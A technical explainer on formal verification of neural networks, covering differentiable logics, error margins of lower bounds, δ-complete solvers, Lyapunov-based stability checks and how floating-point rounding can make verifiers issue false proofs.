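The threshold property gives the clearest comparison of DL2, STL and QLL, because it contains no "and" or "or" and the three logics differ only in the range of their values. Attacks found no violations in any of the networks trained with these logics, but Marabou could prove the property about four times as often for STL and QLL as for DL2. This fits the idea that a signed value helps training, although Flinkow and colleagues also suggest that the range of a signed value better matches the range of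 the ordinary training objective.

A signed value is not enough, since STL did no better than ordinary training on the second property. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 23.2 percentage points for QLL's 46.0%. Flinkow and colleagues describe their experiments as purely demonstrative.

QLL differs from f in how it combines clauses. The ordinary minimum depends only on the lowest clause, so improving any other clause has no effect, as with the robot's battery. This gives training nothing to work with on the other clauses. QLL therefore uses a smooth version. With the sign convention used here, "a and b" becomes

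−(1/p)·log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

where a larger p brings the result closer to the true minimum. Every clause now has some influence on the result, and the lowest has the most.

But the smoothing shifts the values. In these experiments p was 5. If two clauses joined by "and" both have the value 0.1, the formula gives about −0.04 instead of their minimum, 0.1, so a true property gets a negative number. The formula for "or" shifts values upward. If both clauses are false with the value −0.1, the smooth maximum is about +0.04, so a false property gets a positive number. Flinkow and colleagues prove that the sign matches the truth value only in the limit where p is infinite and the formulas become the ordinary minimum and maximum.

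## How much error in the minimum can be tolerated

The smoothing in QLL lowered a minimum of 0.1 to −0.04, which reversed the verdict. If both clauses had the value 1, the same smoothing would give 0.86, and the verdict would still be right. The error is 0.14 in both cases, but it reverses the verdict only when it exceeds the margin.

### Comparing the error with the margin

If a method's lower bound is below the global minimum f* by g, the bound is f* − g. A positive bound proves the property, so the method succeeds exactly when the margin f* is greater than the error g. Disproving the property takes only one input where f is negative, even if f is much lower elsewhere.

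On the square where both inputs lie between −2 and 2, the toy network's output y ranges from −4 to 0. For the property y > −b, f is y + b and f* is b − 4. Interval arithmetic gives y ≥ −8 on the whole square, y ≥ −6 on each half and y ≥ −4 on each quadrant, so its error in the minimum is 4, 2 and 0 respectively. Changing b shifts f* and the bounds on f equally, so these errors stay the same.

| Property | f* | Bound from the whole square (error 4) | Bound from halves (error 2) | Bound from quadrants (error 0) | What settles it |
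|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y > −9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | The first bound |
| y > −7 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | Halves |
| y > −5 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 1 | Quadrants |
| y > −3 | −1 | −5 | −3 | −1 | The input (1.8, 1.8) |

In the last row, f is −0.6 at (1.8, 1.8), which is enough to disprove the property even though f falls to −1 at the corner (2, 2). A search for counterexamples can miss the minimum by any amount smaller than the worst violation and still succeed, so bad failures are easier to find than mild ones. Counterexamples fill a sixteenth of the square for y > −3, where the worst violation is 1, and nine sixteenths for y > −1, where it is 3.

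On the one-input curve, relaxing two ReLUs jointly cut the error from 4.5 to about 0.57. By the same rule, we then have to raise the curve by only 1.6, instead of more than 5.5, before the bound proves that the curve stays positive.

A verifier can't apply the rule directly because f* and g are unknown, but it can put an upper limit on g by evaluating f at some input. The minimum lies between the lower bound L and that value U, so g is at most U − L. For y > −5 on the whole square, L is −3 and f(1.8, 1.8) is 1.4, so the error of the bound is at most 4.4, and its actual value is 4.

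### When the bounds straddle zero

A search for the minimum that stops at a tolerance ε can leave the sign of f* unknown, as it did for y > −5 with ε = 2, where L was −1 and U was 1. This can happen only when f* is within ε of zero, so a property with a margin or a worst violation larger than ε always gets a definite answer.

Even in the undecided case, those two bounds prove y ≥ −6 and disprove y > −4. That may be enough for an engineer who chose −5 because it is a round number. If a component breaks at −5, the search has to continue with a smaller ε, and it might never succeed because f* could be exactly zero.

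The general algorithm that Bunel and colleagues print returns U, the lowest value found, but proving the property requires a positive L. Take the false property y > −3.9, for which f* is −0.1. Suppose the search has reached the quadrants, so L is −0.1, but the lowest value it has found is 0.3, at (1.8, 1.8). With ε = 0.5 it stops and returns 0.3. Anyone who took this for the minimum would wrongly conclude that the property holds.

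### δ-complete procedures

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) made this kind of tolerance a formal standard for solvers in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*. Their formulas can include functions such as sine, and no algorithm can decide every such formula exactly. They therefore require a solver to return one of two answers. "Unsat" means that the formula has no solution. "δ-sat" means that a slightly weaker formula, in which each equation can be off by up to δ, has one. For example, x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ δ.

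For verification, the formula states that some input in the domain has f ≤ 0. "Unsat" then proves the property, while "δ-sat" means only that f ≤ δ at some input. The solver must return "unsat" if f* is greater than δ, and "δ-sat" if f* is zero or negative. If f* is between 0 and δ, both results are true, so the solver may return either. For y > −5, where f* is 1, a solver with δ = 0.5 must return "unsat", but one with δ = 2 may return either result.

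With a tolerance of δ, an "unsat" result is still a full proof, but a "δ-sat" result can be a false alarm if the margin is no greater than δ. Gao and colleagues defend these false alarms by arguing that a system which a small perturbation would make unsafe "can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". This is persuasive if δ matches errors that the system really has. But δ is in the units of f, so its meaning, like the margin's, depends on how f is scaled.

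The proof that such a procedure exists uses a grid of inputs fine enough that f changes by less than δ/4 between any input and the nearest grid point. We compute f at each grid point to within δ/8, and answer "δ-sat" if any computed value is at most δ/2 and "unsat" otherwise. If some computed value is at most δ/2, the true value there is at most 5δ/8, so "δ-sat" is correct. If every computed value is above δ/2, f is above 3δ/8 at every grid point and above δ/8 at every other input, so "unsat" is correct.

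For the toy network with δ = 1, a grid spacing of 0.2 is fine enough and gives 441 points. For a 784-pixel image, a grid with just two values per pixel would have about 10²³⁶ points. Practical solvers split the domain instead, and Gao and colleagues give conditions under which one common method of this type is δ-complete.

The companion paper *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) calls the overlap between the two answers a "grey area" and formulas outside it δ-robust. It suggests that people who use numerical methods probably already assume that their formulas are δ-robust. One of its examples is Flyspeck, a project to check a proof about the densest packing of spheres, which involved thousands of non-linear inequalities.

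Verifying linear properties of ReLU networks is decidable without a tolerance, since a verifier can in principle check every activation pattern. A tolerance becomes necessary when the network is part of a larger system, such as a pendulum whose motion depends on the sine of an angle.

### Properties whose minimum is zero

Some true properties have no margin because f* is zero by construction. Monotonicity was one example, and the stability of a controlled system is another. Suppose a controller must return a pendulum to its equilibrium. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every time step from every state except the equilibrium, and certain further conditions hold, the system approaches the equilibrium.

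Let x′ be the state that follows x, and let f(x) = V(x) − V(x′), the amount by which V falls. At the equilibrium, x′ = x, so f is zero there and no verifier can find a positive lower bound.

Li, Zhong and colleagues describe two remedies in their tutorial on α,β-CROWN. The first is a small tolerance. One of their code examples requires

V(x′) − V(x) + 0.1·V(x) < 10⁻⁶

The term 0.1·V(x) requires V to fall by about a tenth at each step. Without it, a check with this tolerance would prove little. For example, if a system has one state x between −1 and 1 that grows by one part in ten million at every step, x never returns to zero. But with V = x², V rises by at most about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per step, which is well within the tolerance, so the system would pass the check without the term.

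With the extra term, the next value of V is below 0.9·V + 10⁻⁶. Repeating this drives V down towards 10⁻⁵, where 0.9·V + 10⁻⁶ equals V. The check therefore proves that the system, provided it stays inside the domain, settles into a small region around the equilibrium, but not that it reaches the equilibrium.

The second remedy, which they use for systems in continuous time, leaves out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The verifier checks only states where V lies between two positive numbers, c₁ and c₂. For example, suppose x moves at the rate −x and V is again x², so V falls at the rate 2x². If we require V to fall at a rate of at least V, the surplus is x². The smallest surplus is zero over all states but 0.01 over states where V is at least 0.01, so any method with an error below 0.01 can prove the property there. Excluding a smaller region leaves less unproved but requires tighter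 bounds.

The verifier must also show that the system cannot leave through the sides of the domain. If it does, every path that starts where V is at most c₂ enters the region where V is at most c₁ in finite time, and stays there. Li, Zhong and colleagues say that this "essentially proves" convergence, because the inner region is small in practice. The system's behaviour inside that region remains unproved, which is harmless if the machine only has to stay close to its target.

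### Rounding and false proofs

Relaxation errors make a lower bound too low, so they can prevent a proof but cannot create a false one. Rounding errors can go in either direction. They occur in the verifier's calculations and in the network when it runs on real hardware, although most proofs assume that the network computes in exact arithmetic.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point error can produce wrong verdicts. They found images for which MIPVerify, a complete verifier, declared a network robust even though the network, when run, misclassified a permitted variant of the image. The networks were ordinary image classifiers trained to be robust, and only the images were chosen to cause wrong verdicts. When they also designed the network, they got wrong results from CROWN, an incomplete verifier.

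They also prove that every useful classifier has some inputs with tiny margins. Suppose a continuous network is robust around one image of a class but assigns some other image to a different class. As we gradually turn the first image into the second, the minimum of f over all permitted changes to the current image varies continuously from a positive to a negative number, so it passes through every value in between. For any positive number E, however small, some image therefore has a minimum between 0 and E. If rounding can shift f by E, there are always images for which the proof is unreliable, although the theorem doesn't show how common they are.

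Szász and colleagues describe work from 2021 in which Zombori and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that a complete verifier missed because of numerical error in its optimisation software. When Szász and colleagues repeated the test, three verifiers that use such software failed, while five configurations based on bound propagation passed.

Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently in use than in the proof, and bound propagation did not protect against them. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The accuracy of others depended on the software library, the processor or the number of images processed at once. They tested ten configurations of eight verifiers on four kinds of network. All ten detected the hidden behaviour in the easiest kind, four detected it in a harder kind, and none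 detected it in the other two.

For one of those two, the behaviour did not appear in any of the eight environments they tried. They argue that verifiers should find it anyway, because it is hard to list every order in which a complex system might do its additions.

All these networks were designed to deceive, but Toby Murray also examined normally trained ones in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. He searched for false certificates from a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic, so that only rounding in the network itself could cause mistakes. For three image classifiers, he found no false certificates for ordinary test images and the usual sizes of change. He found them only for specially chosen images and changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶.

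Murray then altered the weights to amplify the rounding errors. This lowered each network's accuracy by less than two percentage points, but the search now refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates at the usual sizes. Rounding is therefore a much greater danger when the network comes from someone who may want to mislead the verifier.

### Outward rounding, checkable proofs and tests

A verifier can account for rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With interval arithmetic, this guarantees that the exact value lies within the computed range. Szász and colleagues prove that the range also contains the deployed network's value if the verifier uses the same number format and adds the numbers in the same order. If the order is unknown or varies between runs, the deployed network's value can fall outside the range. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard,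 and conclude that a sound verifier will have to make strong assumptions about where the network runs. Jia and Rinard suggest using quantised networks instead, since these can avoid floating-point arithmetic.

Another approach is to have the verifier produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) work with tree-shaped proofs. Each branching point splits on the state of a ReLU, and each leaf lists multipliers that combine the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction.

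For the toy property y > −5, the tree needs only one split, on the first ReLU, which is the same split that settled the problem for Reluplex. In each of the two cases, one of the ReLU outputs v₁ and v₂ is 0 and the other is at most 4. A counterexample would need y ≤ −5, so y + v₁ + v₂ would be at most −1, but the network requires this sum to be 0. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover everything, that the bounds on v₁ and v₂ are justified, and that the sums are right.

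For larger networks these proofs become enormous, partly because the verifier records many bounds that the proof doesn't need. Isac and colleagues trace each contradiction back to the bounds it depends on and delete the rest. Their best method reduced the size of proofs by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark, and the time to check them by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

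A checked proof protects against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier. But its equations describe the network in exact arithmetic, so the proof doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network.

Developers can also test verifiers on questions with known answers, as SoundnessBench does with planted counterexamples. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports such a test, with 912 questions, for general program verifiers, which analyse a network as code and can account for its actual arithmetic. In the simplest configuration, CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones, all of them false alarms. PeSCo reported ten false properties as true. ESBMC gave no wrong answers but settled only 162 questions, and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. According to Murray, the largest network in this benchmark has 170,000 parameters, fewer than the smallest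 one in his own tests.

### Checking counterexamples in the 2026 competition

Rounding makes counterexamples uncertain too, because the verifier that reports one and the software that checks it may compute slightly different outputs for the same input. The 2026 competition rule that Ladner and colleagues describe therefore allows errors of up to 10⁻⁴ in the outputs but none in the inputs.

The input must lie exactly within the domain, because a tolerance there would enlarge the region that the property covers. If f can change a thousand times as fast as the input, an input only 0.0001 outside the domain could lower f by 0.1.

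Counterexamples whose outputs fall just short of violating the property form a separate class, "correct with tolerance", which earns full points but can't overturn a proof. When f* is between 0 and 10⁻⁴, a proof and a counterexample can therefore both earn points, just as a δ-complete solver may give either answer in the grey area.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. A strict check alone would penalise tools for genuine counterexamples that the reference software computes slightly differently, while a general tolerance could make a true property count as false. The rule avoids both problems, but the reference software also rounds. If it computes −10⁻⁸ where the exact value is 10⁻⁸, it can confirm a counterexample to a property that is true in exact arithmetic, and a tool with a correct proof would lose points. Using fixed software versions makes such verdicts reproducible,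 though another computer might still give a different one.

The tolerance is also absolute, so its effect depends on the scale of the outputs. Near 1,500, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a tolerance of 0.0001 is smaller than the gap between them.

### How large a margin is enough

Suppose the verifier rounds outwards, so its own rounding can only lower the bound and is included in g. Let E be the most that rounding can lower f when the network runs. The deployed network is certain to satisfy the property if the bound f* − g is greater than E, so the margin f* must exceed g + E for this guarantee.

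For the toy network, E is tiny. The only operation that rounds is the sum x₁ + x₂, which is at most 4 in absolute value. In 32-bit arithmetic the relative error of one operation is at most 2⁻²⁴, so y is off by at most 0.00000024. In 16-bit arithmetic the error is at most 0.002. A margin of 1 is ample in both cases, but a margin of 0.001 would be safe only in 32-bit arithmetic.

Errors accumulate in larger networks. The worst-case error of a long sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms, as long as the error stays small. Each layer also passes on the errors of earlier layers, and can enlarge them by as much as its weights can stretch a list of numbers. The table shows the worst-case error for one sum of 3,072 products, the first step in classifying a small colour photograph. The last column gives the sizes of change at which Murray found false certificates for normally trained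 networks.

| Arithmetic | Relative error of one operation | Error of the sum, relative to the total size of its terms | Changes with false certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.0005 | 3.5 | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| 32-bit | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0002 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Murray's own certifier adds these errors to the ordinary Lipschitz check. The winning class's lead at an image must exceed the Lipschitz constant times the permitted change, plus two allowances for rounding. The first covers the error at the image itself, because the lead is computed by a network that rounds, and the second covers the worst error at any permitted variant of the image.

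A second version of the certifier needs smaller allowances. It also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic, measures how much the two runs differ, and uses the measured sizes of values inside the network instead of worst-case estimates. The next table shows how many test images or records each version could certify for networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Task | Rounding ignored | Worst-case allowance | Allowance with measurements |
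|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Particle physics records | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Small colour photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The photographs lose far more than the handwritten characters, although the two networks have the same hidden layers. Murray attributes this to the ratio of the input's size to the permitted change, which is 207 for the photographs and 35 for the characters. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while the rest of the required lead grows with the permitted change. For the photographs, the allowance for rounding was on average slightly larger than the allowance for the change. For the characters, it was 8% as large.

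The allowance also depends on how a verifier tracks rounding. Murray compared his certifier with ERAN, a bound-propagation verifier that adds a rounding term to every multiplication. On four of five image classifiers, ERAN kept between 1.3% and 70% of the verified accuracy it had when it ignored rounding, even in a version that undercounted the errors. Murray's certifier, using measurements, kept at least 98.3% on four of the five and 76.6% on the fifth, which classifies photographs.

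When they allowed for rounding, both tools kept all their certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, but neither could certify anything in 16-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit result may be too pessimistic for hardware that multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds the products in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray leaves that case to future work.
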